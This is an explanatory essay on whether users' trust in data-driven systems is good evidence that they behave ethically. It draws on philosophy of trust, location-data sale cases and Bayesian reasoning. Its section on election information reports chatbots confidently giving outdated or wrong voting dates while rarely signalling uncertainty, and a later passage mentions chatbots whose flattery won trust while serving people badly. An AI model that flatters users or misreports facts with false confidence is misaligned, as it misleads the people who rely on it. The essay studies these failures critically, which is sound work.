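# User Trust and the Ethical Behaviour of Data-Driven Systems

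## Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and ethical behaviour

User trust is the attitude of a person who depends on a product, or on the organisation behind it, and could be let down. A data-driven system is a product or service whose outputs depend on collected data, such as a social media feed, a credit score or a chatbot, together with the organisation that runs it. People who build these systems often treat users' trust as a sign that a system behaves ethically, and its loss as a sign that the system has done harm. Whether trust is good evidence of ethical behaviour depends on distinctions that everyday speech tends to blur.

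Consider a navigation app that finds good routes, but whose operator also sells a record of where each user has driven and mentions the sale only deep in the terms of service. Users rely on the app, since they leave home when it suggests. They may trust it with the route. Some also trust it with their location history, but many have never thought about that. The app is trustworthy for routes but not for location history, although a user who had no way to learn about the sale may have made no mistake in reasoning. The sale is unethical because it wrongs people who never knowingly agreed to it, and it would still wrong them if every route were perfect and no user ever found out.

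Something similar has happened. DW's *Peeping TomTom* (2011) reported that TomTom, then Europe's largest maker of satellite navigation devices, had sold its customers' speed data, which the Dutch police used to decide where to put speed traps. Customers attacked the company online, although the article did not mention any problem with the quality of its routes. TomTom's chief executive apologised and promised to prevent such use in future, but insisted that the data could not be traced to individual drivers.

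In January 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, finalised a settlement with General Motors and its connected-car service OnStar. The agency alleged that the company had used a misleading enrolment process and had sold precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without the drivers' consent. The order bars General Motors from passing such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. In its announcement, the FTC called the conduct an "egregious betrayal of consumers' trust". That phrase implies that drivers had trusted the carmaker with data about their movements, but some may only have relied on the car.

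### Trusting someone to do something

Philosophers mostly treat trust as a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes this form from the political theorist Russell Hardin and remarks that people rarely trust anyone completely. A driver (A) may trust the operator of a navigation app (B) to find a quick route (X) but not to keep her movements private.

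According to the encyclopedia, trusting someone in this way makes the truster vulnerable and involves counting on the other party to be both competent and willing. The driver could miss an appointment if the route is bad, and a stranger could learn of her clinic visits if her location record is exposed. She expects the operator to be competent with maps and traffic when it plans the route, and with security when it stores the record. She also counts on its willingness, because an operator may be able to keep the record private but prefer to sell it. Trust also requires her to remain vulnerable. A driver who inspects every packet of data that leaves her phone reduces her risk, but past some point she is checking on the operator and no longer trusting it.

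The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), prefers a slightly different third term, so that A trusts B with some valued thing C. This version makes it clearer that trust gives B discretion. B must decide how to look after C, and can fail by doing too much as well as too little. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. An operator that mined its location records for signs of depression and sent users unsolicited advice would fail in the same way, even if it meant well.

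Discretion also makes bad conduct easier to hide. Baier observes that surgeons and plumbers can pass off negligence as an honest judgement that turned out badly, and so keep the customer's trust and the opportunity to do further damage. The special risk in trusting is therefore harm that the truster has not yet noticed. This makes it harder to infer an operator's conduct from its users' attitudes, which can respond only to what users notice.

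### What trust adds to reliance

To rely on something is to plan on its working as expected, without expecting good will or commitment from it. This doesn't require certainty, since a driver can plan around a navigation app's arrival time while half doubting it. People rely in this sense on chairs, the weather and one another's habits. Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier points out that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. Failed reliance can only lead to disappointment, whereas a person who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down. Whether a sense of betrayal is good evidence of harm is a separate question.

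Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes trust from reliance. For Baier, it is good will, because the truster depends on the other party caring about her, at least minimally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that it is commitment instead. If a colleague always brings too much lunch to work and you eat the leftovers, you rely on them, but your colleague has promised nothing, so you have no complaint on a day when there are none. If the two of you had agreed to share lunch, your colleague would owe you an apology.

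Hawley's account suits companies rather well. Users may doubt that a corporation bears them any good will, but it does make commitments in its privacy policy and advertising. On her view, users trust the company if they believe it has made a commitment and rely on it to keep it, whatever its motive. One difficulty for the account is that people sometimes trust others to break a commitment. Andrew Kirton describes a sailor from a sunken ship who trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers kept to their duty, and the sailor felt betrayed. Still, both accounts explain why selling the location record differs from sending a driver into a traffic jam.

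Baier allows that people can trust organisations as well as individuals, counting firms and nations among the parties that can take care of what others value. *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?* (Kirby, Kirton and Crean, 2018) likewise treats trustworthiness as something one can ask of a corporation. It is disputed whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it, as *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) acknowledges, but every data-driven system has an operator whom people can trust or distrust.

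Use is therefore poor evidence of trust. Baier imagines shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. They may have to keep buying there, now with suspicion, and she concludes that "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Something similar may be true of chatbots. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that 49% of them used AI chatbots, while 59% distrusted companies to manage the technology responsibly. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, they add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults use a product from an industry they distrust, and the true overlap could be much larger. These attitudes are consistent, since a person can expect a chatbot to draft a decent letter and still expect little of the industry that makes chatbots.

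### Trustworthiness, and two ways of being right to trust

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the other party. A party is trustworthy if it is competent and willing to do what others trust it to do. Trustworthiness, like trust, is usually limited to particular matters. A surgeon can be extremely trustworthy in the operating theatre but very unreliable about repaying loans.

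In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate focuses much more on trust than on trustworthiness. Pollsters can find out quite easily whom people trust. In a 2007 British poll she cites, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures describe the respondents' attitudes. Finding out which doctors and journalists tell the truth is far harder, partly because untrustworthy people have to conceal what they are. O'Neill also rejects the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

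Hardin thought self-interest could be a sufficient motive for trustworthiness: a trustworthy party takes the truster's interests into its own because it wants the relationship to continue. A company that guards its users' data for fear of losing them would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He treats them reliably well, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. He can disregard their interest in not being objectified because they do not know he is objectifying them. Similarly, a company that respects its users' interests only for fear of losing them has much less reason to do so when users would not discover a violation.

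The question "are they right to trust it?" also has two answers, which can differ. Trust is justified when good evidence supports it, even if the trusted party turns out to be untrustworthy. Trust is well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. Suppose one driver reads a navigation company's privacy policy, finds a clean report from an independent auditor, and concludes that the company keeps location records to itself. Her trust is justified, but it is not well-grounded, because the company has deceived the auditor and sells the records. A second driver picks a rival company's app because he likes the logo, and assumes that the company will keep his records private. His trust is not justified, but it is well-grounded, because the company does protect his records, carefully and on principle.

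A survey that asked the two drivers how much they trusted their apps with their location might record the same high score for both, even though one app's company sells the location records and the other's protects them.

### Ethical behaviour in a system that an organisation runs

Trustworthiness is not the same as ethical conduct. Baier points out that exploitation and conspiracy, as much as justice and fellowship, do better where people trust one another. A hired killer, for example, may be entirely trustworthy to the client. Similarly, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a paper on opaque AI systems in war, says that a weapon's skill at acquiring targets may reveal nothing about its moral characteristics, and that a system may strike less effectively because its makers built in safeguards.

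For a data-driven system, ethical behaviour is conduct, by the system and its operator, that wrongs no one it affects, whether or not anyone notices. The definition includes the operator because people in the organisation decide what to collect, what to optimise, whom to sell data to and what to tell users. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) makes the related point that someone who uses an AI system enters an indirect relationship with its developers and deployers, among others. To wrong someone is to violate what they are owed, which can happen without leaving them worse off. For example, an operator that sold a driver's location history would wrong her even if the buyer never opened the file.

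Users are the most obvious people a system can wrong, and the stakes can be high when it handles their location data. The FTC alleged that the data broker Mobilewalla had sold data that included people's visits to healthcare facilities and places of worship.

A system can hold data about people who do not use it. The complaint in *Eppley et al v. The Allstate Corporation et al* alleges that the American insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity built a database of the driving behaviour of more than 45 million Americans. Allstate has 16 million car insurance customers, so if the allegation is true, at least 29 million people in the database were not among them. In related litigation, which a federal judge allowed to continue in March 2026, the alleged method was to pay developers of ordinary phone apps to include tracking code (*MASSIVE WIN FOR PLAINTIFFS*, National Law Review, 2026). A person's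 data could have entered the database through an app that seemed unrelated to insurance.

A system also affects the people it makes decisions about, or helps someone else make decisions about. The FTC noted that insurers could use the kind of data General Motors sold to set their rates, so a driver might be charged a higher premium without seeing any link to the car. Finally, a system can affect bystanders. If the navigation app sends rush-hour traffic down a quiet street, the residents get the noise and the danger. They may never have installed the app, in which case a survey of its users would not record whether they trust it.

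### User trust as a proxy

A proxy is something people measure in place of what they want to know, because they expect the two to move together. O'Neill gives an example from English education. Politicians and parents want to know how good a school is, but that is hard to measure, so league tables use exam passes, which are easy to count. The tables treat passes in all subjects as equal. They also give schools a reason to focus on raising the number of passes, and O'Neill cites Warwick Mansell's book *Education by Numbers* on how far this distorted the teaching that the figures were supposed to measure.

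User trust could serve as a proxy for ethical behaviour because it is easy to ask about and plausibly related to what an operator does. It works as a proxy to the extent that real systems fall into the top left and bottom right cells of the following table. The examples in the table are all invented.

| | The system behaves ethically | The system behaves unethically |
|---|---|---|
| **Users trust it** | A library app recommends books from each reader's loans and deletes the loan records every month, as it promises. Readers trust it with their reading habits. | A sleep tracker gives good advice and has devoted users. Its operator secretly sells their sleep records to life insurers. |
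| **Users distrust it** | A hospital's booking system keeps patient records confidential. A false rumour that it passes them to the police keeps patients away. | A lender's credit score marks applicants down for living in poor districts. Applicants have worked this out and expect unfair treatment. |

Distrust is more than the absence of trust, so the table leaves out people who neither trust nor distrust a system, such as the many drivers who have never wondered what happens to their location history. A survey that forces these people to choose between the two will misclassify them.

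O'Neill gives real examples of the two cells in which trust and ethical behaviour do not match. Investors, including professionals, entrusted billions to Bernard Madoff, who was running a fraud. Parents in Britain and Germany refused the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease, and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles. Treating trust as a sign of good conduct, or distrust as a sign of harm, assumes that such cases are rare. This assumption is harder to check for misplaced trust. Distrust of a blameless system tends to be public, and its operator has every reason to point out the mistake. A system that wrongs people keeps their trust only as long as they do not find out, so any count of known cases will miss some.

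## The argument from user trust to ethical conduct

Someone who treats user trust as a proxy for ethical conduct can grant that users are sometimes badly wrong, as Madoff's investors were, and still think that they are right often enough. The best case for this view runs as follows:

1. Users bear the effects of a product.
2. When the product or its operator mistreats them, they notice.
3. When they notice, they withdraw their trust.
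4. So a product that has kept its users' trust for a long time has probably treated them decently.

The argument is better than it may look. Users use a product daily, on tasks that matter to them, whereas an auditor might see it for two weeks. There are also many users, and one who notices an abuse can tell the rest. If each of 1,000 users independently has a 1% chance of discovering a particular abuse within a year, the chance that nobody discovers it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

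*Ethics and Data Science* (Loukides, Mason and Patil, 2018), a short book for people who build data products, gives the example of Eventbrite, a ticketing site, in its chapter "The five Cs". Observant readers of Eventbrite's user agreement noticed that anyone who listed an event gave the company the right to send a video team to record it, and exclusive copyright in the recordings. Organisers could opt out only by writing to the company. Eventbrite removed the clause after a swift backlash. A few careful readers therefore protected all the organisers, most of whom had probably never read the agreement.

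### The five Cs

Loukides and colleagues think that data collection depends on trust. People hand over their data assuming that they will benefit, that the collector will store it responsibly, and that they won't be harmed. Once a company has broken this trust, they write, "The only way to get trust back is to be trustworthy", and even that takes time. They offer this as advice to developers, not as a way to measure ethics. But if it is literally true, it also provides a way to measure ethics, because a company that has regained its users' trust must have become trustworthy.

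They start from a "golden rule" that developers should treat other people's data as they would want others to treat their own. Because the rule gives little guidance by itself, they add five guidelines, the five Cs. The table shows what each one requires, with examples (some from the chapter) of a failure that users could notice and one that they would probably miss.

| | What it asks of an operator | A failure users could notice | A failure users would probably miss |
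|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Get people's agreement before collecting and using their data | A hospital form that patients must accept whole | A television that records its owner's voice without asking |
| **Clarity** | Tell people plainly what they are agreeing to | An agreement too long to read | One clause of that agreement, which gives away their copyright |
| **Consistency** | Behave predictably over time, and keep data safe throughout | A sudden change in the rules | A theft of data that the company has not announced |
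| **Control and transparency** | Let people see what happens to their data, and change or delete it | No way to delete an account | A "deleted" record that stays on a server |
| **Consequences and harm** | Work out in advance who could get hurt | An advertisement that reveals a secret to the family | A burglar who combines running routes with data from smart locks |

The failures in the last column are a problem for the argument, as Loukides and colleagues acknowledge. Users feel abused by malicious advertisements and misleading content, which they can see, but they also suffer abuses "they don't even know about". A loan applicant who is turned down does not know whether a system trained on biased data made the decision, so she may not realise that anyone has mistreated her. The calculation about 1,000 users does not work for abuses of this kind, because each user's chance of discovering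 them may be close to zero, and more users with the same limited view add little. A company could then regain its users' trust by ending only the abuses they had noticed.

Sometimes the operator does not know either. In 2018 Strava, an app for runners and cyclists, made its data public to help people find new routes, and unintentionally revealed military bases and patrol routes in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American personnel had been wearing GPS devices. The release allowed people exploring the data to spot the problem. According to the O'Reilly chapter, the data was already dangerous before its release, since an attacker could have stolen it without Strava recognising the damage.

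### Wrong answers that look like right ones

Chatbots' errors about voting are a current example of failures that users cannot easily see. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good published results from a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, with questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or got a stated fact wrong, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter into a mistake such as missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

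Errors depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Gardner reports that 5.1% of answers across the whole test, which also covered candidates and their policies, contained at least one clear factual error, and that Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, had found a similar overall rate in June. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten states and judged 12% of the English answers inaccurate or outdated. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as November 4, a day late. Another 16% of answers were correct at their core but ambiguous or incomplete, and a voter who followed them could still have missed a deadline or had a ballot rejected. The researchers asked each question only once. They picked the states partly because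 their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so error rates elsewhere may well be lower.

Users would have struggled to tell the good answers from the bad. The cited sources would not have helped much, since de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between the kinds of sources a model cited and its accuracy. Users also cannot count on a warning. When the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested chatbots on questions about public services, the chatbots rarely indicated that they did not know an answer, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Someone who uses only one chatbot never sees that another would have given the right date. A voter who acts on a wrong date may find out when an official turns her away, but she may blame the county rather than the chatbot.

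Refusals, by contrast, are obvious to users. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish-language voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If users judge a chatbot by the failures they can see, they may lose trust in one that declines to answer and keep trusting one that confidently gives the wrong day.

Both tests examined answers, not voters, so they do not show that anyone kept trusting a chatbot that had misled them. A wrong date is also primarily a failure of competence. Whether the operator has also wronged the voter depends on how much care it took and what it told her about the risk of error. Still, a voter can check an election date on a government website. If people often miss errors they could look up, they have little chance of detecting the sale of their data, which they usually cannot look up.

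### What the operator stands to lose

An operator with its own reasons to keep its users might treat them well even where they would not notice the difference. This is the idea behind Hardin's theory of encapsulated interest, in which a trustworthy party looks after the truster's interests because it wants the relationship to continue. Cook explains in *Trust in Society* that the theory also covers people who care about each other's welfare, such as a mother and child, but leaves out someone who helps purely because it is right.

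The theory repairs part of the argument. A company that depends on subscriptions wants its users to renew. If they would leave after discovering an abuse, the company has a reason to avoid abuses even before anyone notices one. Users therefore do not need to catch every violation, as long as the company fears being caught.

The strength of that reason depends on the sums involved. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator could earn $2 million by selling its users' location records and would lose $20 million in business if they found out. If it cares only about money, it will refrain only when the chance of discovery is above 10%. If half of the users who want to leave have nowhere else to go, the loss falls to $10 million, and the operator will refrain only when the chance is above 20%. Such an operator would therefore expect to profit from an abuse that is almost impossible to discover,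 even if it values its users' business highly.

The employer who treats the women on his staff well only for the sake of his daydreams shows the same gap in Hardin's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory describes reliability rather than trustworthiness. A defender of the proxy could reply that users need decent conduct and can do without noble motives. That is fair as far as the employer's visible conduct goes, but an outsider cannot tell from the women's trust that he disregards one of their interests.

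The problem is worse for companies with many users. Hardin's theory concerns a relationship between two parties, but a company with ten million users has an interest in keeping users in general, which is different from keeping any particular one. It could mistreat the 1% who dispute their bills and lose all of them with little effect on its revenue. Crooked Timber's *Trust and interests* (2007), a blog post by an academic who studies the subject, argues more generally that powerful people mostly have little interest in being trustworthy towards weaker ones unless someone outside the relationship can punish them.

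People also probably do not work out an institution's interests before they trust it. *Finding Trust in Government* argues against Hardin that citizens can trust a government even if they cannot calculate the interests of its representatives. If so, people can presumably trust a large company in the same way, and their trust need not indicate whether the company's interests match their own.

### Users as judges of their own treatment

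Users' trust matters for a democratic reason, whether or not it predicts anything, because users have a claim to be heard about how an operator treats them. An ethics board that declared a product acceptable while most of its users felt misused would owe them an explanation. Some questions are also partly for users to settle. For example, whether it is all right for a running club to publish its members' times depends a good deal on whether the members mind.

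This gives users authority over what they will accept, but they may still not know what an operator is doing. A driver is the best judge of whether she objects to the sale of her location history, but she has no special insight into whether her navigation company is selling it. When users say they trust an operator, they may be expressing a considered view of practices they know about, which deserves respect, or they may be guessing about practices they have never seen. If they are guessing, the respectful response is to tell them the facts and ask again.

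### More trust, or better placed trust

In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls raising trust a stupid aim and proposes replacing it with more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. On this view, raising a company's trust score from 60 to 80 has no value in itself. It means more people are right about the company if it deserves trust, but it exposes more people to an untrustworthy company if it does not.

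O'Neill advises judging trustworthiness first, by asking whether a party is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant matter. A party can have some of these qualities and lack others. O'Neill has competent and honest friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they are forgetful. A navigation company that finds excellent routes every day while lying about its sale of location records is competent and reliable at navigation but dishonest. A user who sees only the routes has evidence about the company's competence and reliability, but not about its honesty.

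Such mistakes can last for years. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), O'Neill notes that Madoff got away with his fraud for almost two decades, and that many failures of trustworthiness exploit the fact that one side knows much more than the other. This weakens the claim that lasting trust is especially good evidence. Twenty years of trust in a restaurant is strong evidence because its customers have tasted the food, but a fund manager with false accounts can keep his clients' trust for just as long if nobody exposes him.

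Another difficulty is that users copy one another. In her lecture on auditors, O'Neill mentions evidence from behavioural economics that people herd and imitate. The calculation about 1,000 users assumed that each had an independent chance of discovering an abuse. If 990 of them joined because the first ten seemed happy, their trust adds little to the evidence from those ten.

However, Cook describes experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and collaborators in which generally trusting people were better than distrustful people at telling which partners would cooperate and which would defect. So a trusting person is not necessarily gullible. But this skill depends on signs, which can mislead. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta, also in Cook's volume, call this the secondary problem of trust. Before I can decide whether to trust you, I have to decide whether to trust the signs that you are trustworthy,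 because an opportunist may be mimicking them.

O'Neill's own example of a good sign is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back and refunds her without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, which she regards as very good evidence. This is partly because the policy would be expensive to fake, since a shop that sold bad socks would soon be paying many refunds. By contrast, a website statement about how much a company values its users' privacy costs a dishonest company no more than an honest one.

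### Trust that would change if the system changed

A survey that finds high trust does not show what caused the trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020) define warranted trust by its cause. They use the term "contract" for a specific thing that a person trusts an AI model to do, such as making correct predictions or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it, and a person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if somebody altered the model's ability to keep the contract.

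Their example is a model with a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because projects with large budgets tend to produce both, but neither causes the other. If a user trusts the model's predictions because of the interface, her trust would stay the same even if someone ruined the predictions. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the predictions are excellent. The driver who chose a navigation app for its logo was in this position. His trust was well-grounded, since the company did protect his records, but he would have kept trusting the app for its logo even if the company had begun to sell them.

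A proxy can be useful without a causal link, as long as there is a correlation. Thermometer readings and ice-cream sales both rise in summer, so either is some guide to the other. Similarly, someone choosing between two unfamiliar products could reasonably pick the one with the better interface. But this correlation exists because companies with larger budgets can spend more on both the model and the interface, and it disappears once a company with a poor model spends its money on design. Companies have a strong incentive to do that if investors or regulators start to treat users' trust as the measure of quality.

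A correlation of this kind is also useless for monitoring. Suppose a navigation company starts selling location records in March and uses its April trust survey to check whether it has done anything wrong. If its users' trust depends on the quality of the routes, the score will not change. Inferring harm from a fall in trust has the same weakness, because a clumsy redesign could lower the score without any change in how the company handles data.

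Jacovi and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much trust is warranted. An experimenter measures people's trust in a model, changes the model's actual trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it, and then measures their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. This is practical for accuracy but awkward for ethical conduct, since an operator that began to mistreat people to see whether they noticed would be wronging them. The operator could harmlessly run the experiment in the other direction, by stopping an existing abuse, but it would have to do so without an announcement, which might raise trust whether or not the abuse had stopped.

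Their definition of trustworthiness mentions only capability, which makes sense for a model. An operator also has to be willing.

### How much trust should change one's mind

In a hypothetical set of 100 products, 60 behave ethically and 40 do not. Users place high trust in 80% of the ethical products and 50% of the unethical ones, which makes 48 ethical and 20 unethical products with high trust. Learning that users highly trust a randomly chosen product therefore raises the probability that it is ethical from 60% to 48/68, or about 71%.

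The table repeats the calculation with other invented percentages. Its last column gives the probability for products that lack high trust.

| Ethical products with high trust | Unethical products with high trust | Probability of ethical conduct, given high trust | Probability of ethical conduct, without high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (48 of 60) | 50% (20 of 40) | 71% | 38% |
| 80% (48 of 60) | 10% (4 of 40) | 92% | 25% |
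| 60% (36 of 60) | 70% (28 of 40) | 56% | 67% |

Ethical products win high trust equally often in the first two rows, but high trust is much stronger evidence of ethical conduct in the second, where users rarely trust an unethical product. In the last row, high trust is evidence against ethical conduct. This could happen if the methods that win trust also harm people, and in some experiments people have put more trust in chatbots whose flattery served them badly.

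Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the general pattern. The starting odds of ethical conduct are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The new odds are 1.5 times the share of ethical products that have high trust, divided by the share of unethical products that have it. In the first row the ratio of these shares is 80/50, or 1.6, so the new odds are 2.4 to 1, a probability of about 71%. The ratio is 8 in the second row and about 0.86 in the third. When it is 1, trust is no evidence either way. If users highly trusted 80% of both ethical and unethical products, a survey would find high trust in 80% of all products, but the probability of ethical conduct would stay at 60%.

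The chance that a highly trusted product is ethical also depends on how common ethical products are. In an industry where only 20 products in 100 are ethical, the percentages in the first row would give 16 ethical products and 40 unethical ones with high trust, so a highly trusted product would have only a 29% chance of being ethical.

Nobody knows the true percentages for data-driven systems. To estimate them, a researcher would need a sample of products whose conduct she had established without relying on user trust. She would probably count some products with well-hidden abuses as ethical. Those abuses are the least likely to reduce users' trust, so her estimate would overstate how strongly trust indicates ethical conduct.

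### When trust is good evidence

Trust is strong evidence when few unethical products enjoy it, as in the second row of the table. Four conditions make that more likely.

Users' trust is good evidence of ethical conduct only if users, or people who can report to them, can see the conduct in question. This condition can hold for one part of a product and fail for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether trust in a whole company is good evidence.

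The argument assumes that users can judge what they see, but publishing information is not enough to ensure this. O'Neill and Bardrick observe that public material is often inaccessible, unintelligible or impossible to assess for people with less time or knowledge. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and others in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models.

**Users are free to leave.** An operator has more to lose by mistreating users when they can leave easily. When leaving is hard, as it often is on a platform where all of one's friends are, continued use is a poor sign of trust, and the risk of losing users does little to restrain the operator. Departures can also bias surveys of trust. If 300 of 1,000 users discover an abuse and quit, a survey of the remaining 700 may find more trust than before, so a fair survey has to include the people who left.

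**The argument assumes that trust comes only from ethical conduct.** A polished interface, a famous brand, a flattering tone and the example of other users can each raise trust without any change in the operator's conduct. The more of a product's trust comes from such sources, the closer the ratio in the calculation gets to 1, and it can fall below 1 if unethical operators use them more than ethical ones do.

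Even when all four conditions hold, users' trust is mainly evidence of how an operator treats its users, and a product can also affect people who never chose it.

If a news app promises to send no notifications after nine in the evening, a user needs no expertise to know that a buzz at eleven breaks the promise. She can switch to another app in a minute, and the typeface is unlikely to make her believe the promise if her phone keeps waking her up. If a million people have trusted the app on this point for three years, it almost certainly keeps the promise. If the same people also trust the app not to sell their reading history, their trust is much weaker evidence, because none of them can see whether it does.

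## What users trust, and what a trust rating measures

A reader who says she trusts a news app may mean the software, which keeps her phone quiet at night, the company that stores her reading history, or the privacy law that limits what the company can do with it. A survey question such as "How much do you trust this app?" does not distinguish between them. Researchers need to know what the reader was rating to learn about ethical conduct from her answer.

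Official documents on AI are not much clearer. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which applies trustworthiness to the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the social and technical systems around it. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) analysed roughly 100 guidelines and similar documents from governments, companies and research institutes. She found that they lump together trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology. They also link trustworthiness to so many good things, from privacy to economic growth, that she fears it will become a buzzword.

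### Software, company and rules

According to *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020), eBay buyers rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest related products, but they trust the company to protect them from scams. A buyer has reason to be annoyed if a bug loses her bid, but she could reasonably feel betrayed by the company if it knew that a seller was a fraud and left the listing up.

Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a duality of trust, in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. They also describe procedural trust, which rests on rules and formal procedures. For example, a woman might connect a budgeting app to her bank account without knowing anything about its maker, because a regulator licenses such apps. She would have little reason to change her mind if another company bought the app, as long as the licence still applied.

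Duenser and Douglas note that people may dislike a company's values but still expect its product to work, or have confidence in the regulations it follows. Regulations can also make a company seem less trustworthy, because customers may attribute its good behaviour to the rules. A company in a strictly regulated industry may therefore behave well and still receive a low trust rating.

### The argument that machines cannot be trusted

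Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the Commission's expert group, called its guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He wrote in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

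Ryan argues that AI can meet some of the conditions for trust, since a passenger in a self-driving car may think it drives well and be badly hurt if it doesn't. But trust also involves a belief about the other party's motive, such as good will (Baier) or commitment (Hawley). In Ryan's view, AI can have neither, because good will requires the capacity to care, and a commitment requires someone others can hold responsible.

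A third theory defines trust as only a rational prediction that the other party will perform. AI easily meets this definition, but Ryan replies that the theory describes reliance rather than trust, because it ignores motives. He argues that a machine can disappoint people but not betray them, and uses an example from Herman Tavani. Tavani imagines that his wife urgently needs to get to hospital and that his robot chauffeur refuses his order to drive through a red light. He feels let down, but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

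Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches the same conclusion by asking what trust is for. People depend on one another, and trust can make this less risky because a trustworthy person treats being trusted as an extra reason to act. A friend may keep a secret partly because you are counting on her. In a blog post about the article, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, he observes that YouTube's recommendations do not improve because a viewer trusts them, and that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn does not affect its next route. He accepts that people can trust institutions, but only if the people who work in them respond to trust, so a hospital whose staff were indifferent to patients' trust would not be trustworthy, even if its care were perfect.

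This argument is weaker for chatbots than for maps. A user can type that she is about to take a drug based on the answer, and the answer may become more careful. Friends also learn largely through words that someone is counting on them, which weakens a reply Pepijn Al could give, that the chatbot is responding to her words and not to her trust. His article limits its claim to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and a general-purpose chatbot may not be one.

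The argument from responsibility does not depend on how well software responds. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, it cannot pay compensation or answer to a court, but its operator can. Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy would help companies blame their products, as if a carmaker could escape liability for a crash by saying the car made the decision. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that build and use a system, because the system may contain a rule against running red lights without understanding it, and punishment does not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

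### Replies from defenders of trust in AI

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as good will or commitment. On this view, a trustworthy AI system must at least be reliable. One can establish its reliability without understanding its inner workings, for example by examining its technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and whether its results survive scrutiny by other experts. A cancer detector could meet all three criteria and still miss one patient's cancer. It is harder to say what the extra factor could be for a machine.

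In some accounts, trust begins when people stop checking. Durán and Pozzi describe one by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, in which a doctor monitors a medical AI system's recommendations, finds them good, and eventually uses them without seeking further evidence. *Caveat usor* (2023) similarly defines trust in an AI system as an attitude of not questioning its output on a given subject. Durán and Pozzi object that people rely on many things without checking them, so it is unclear why not checking should count as more than reliance. Even if this is trust, it is trust in how well the system performs, and the doctor may have no view on whether the system's maker obtained the training data fairly.

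Other defenders argue that machines have something like agency or obligations. Georg Starke and colleagues compare AI to the Berlin key, which cannot be taken out of a door until the door is locked. The key helps enforce a rule, so they regard it as an agent in a very weak sense. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such weak agency is enough for responsibility. Kelp and Simion (2025) argue instead that AI systems have functions, and that a thing with a function has something it should do, just as a heart should pump blood. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks their account works well for AI that diagnoses cancer but is hard to extend to other kinds.

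Even if the account does extend, a system can do what it should in this sense without behaving ethically. For example, if the function of a social media feed is to keep people scrolling, it does what it should when it keeps them up until three in the morning.

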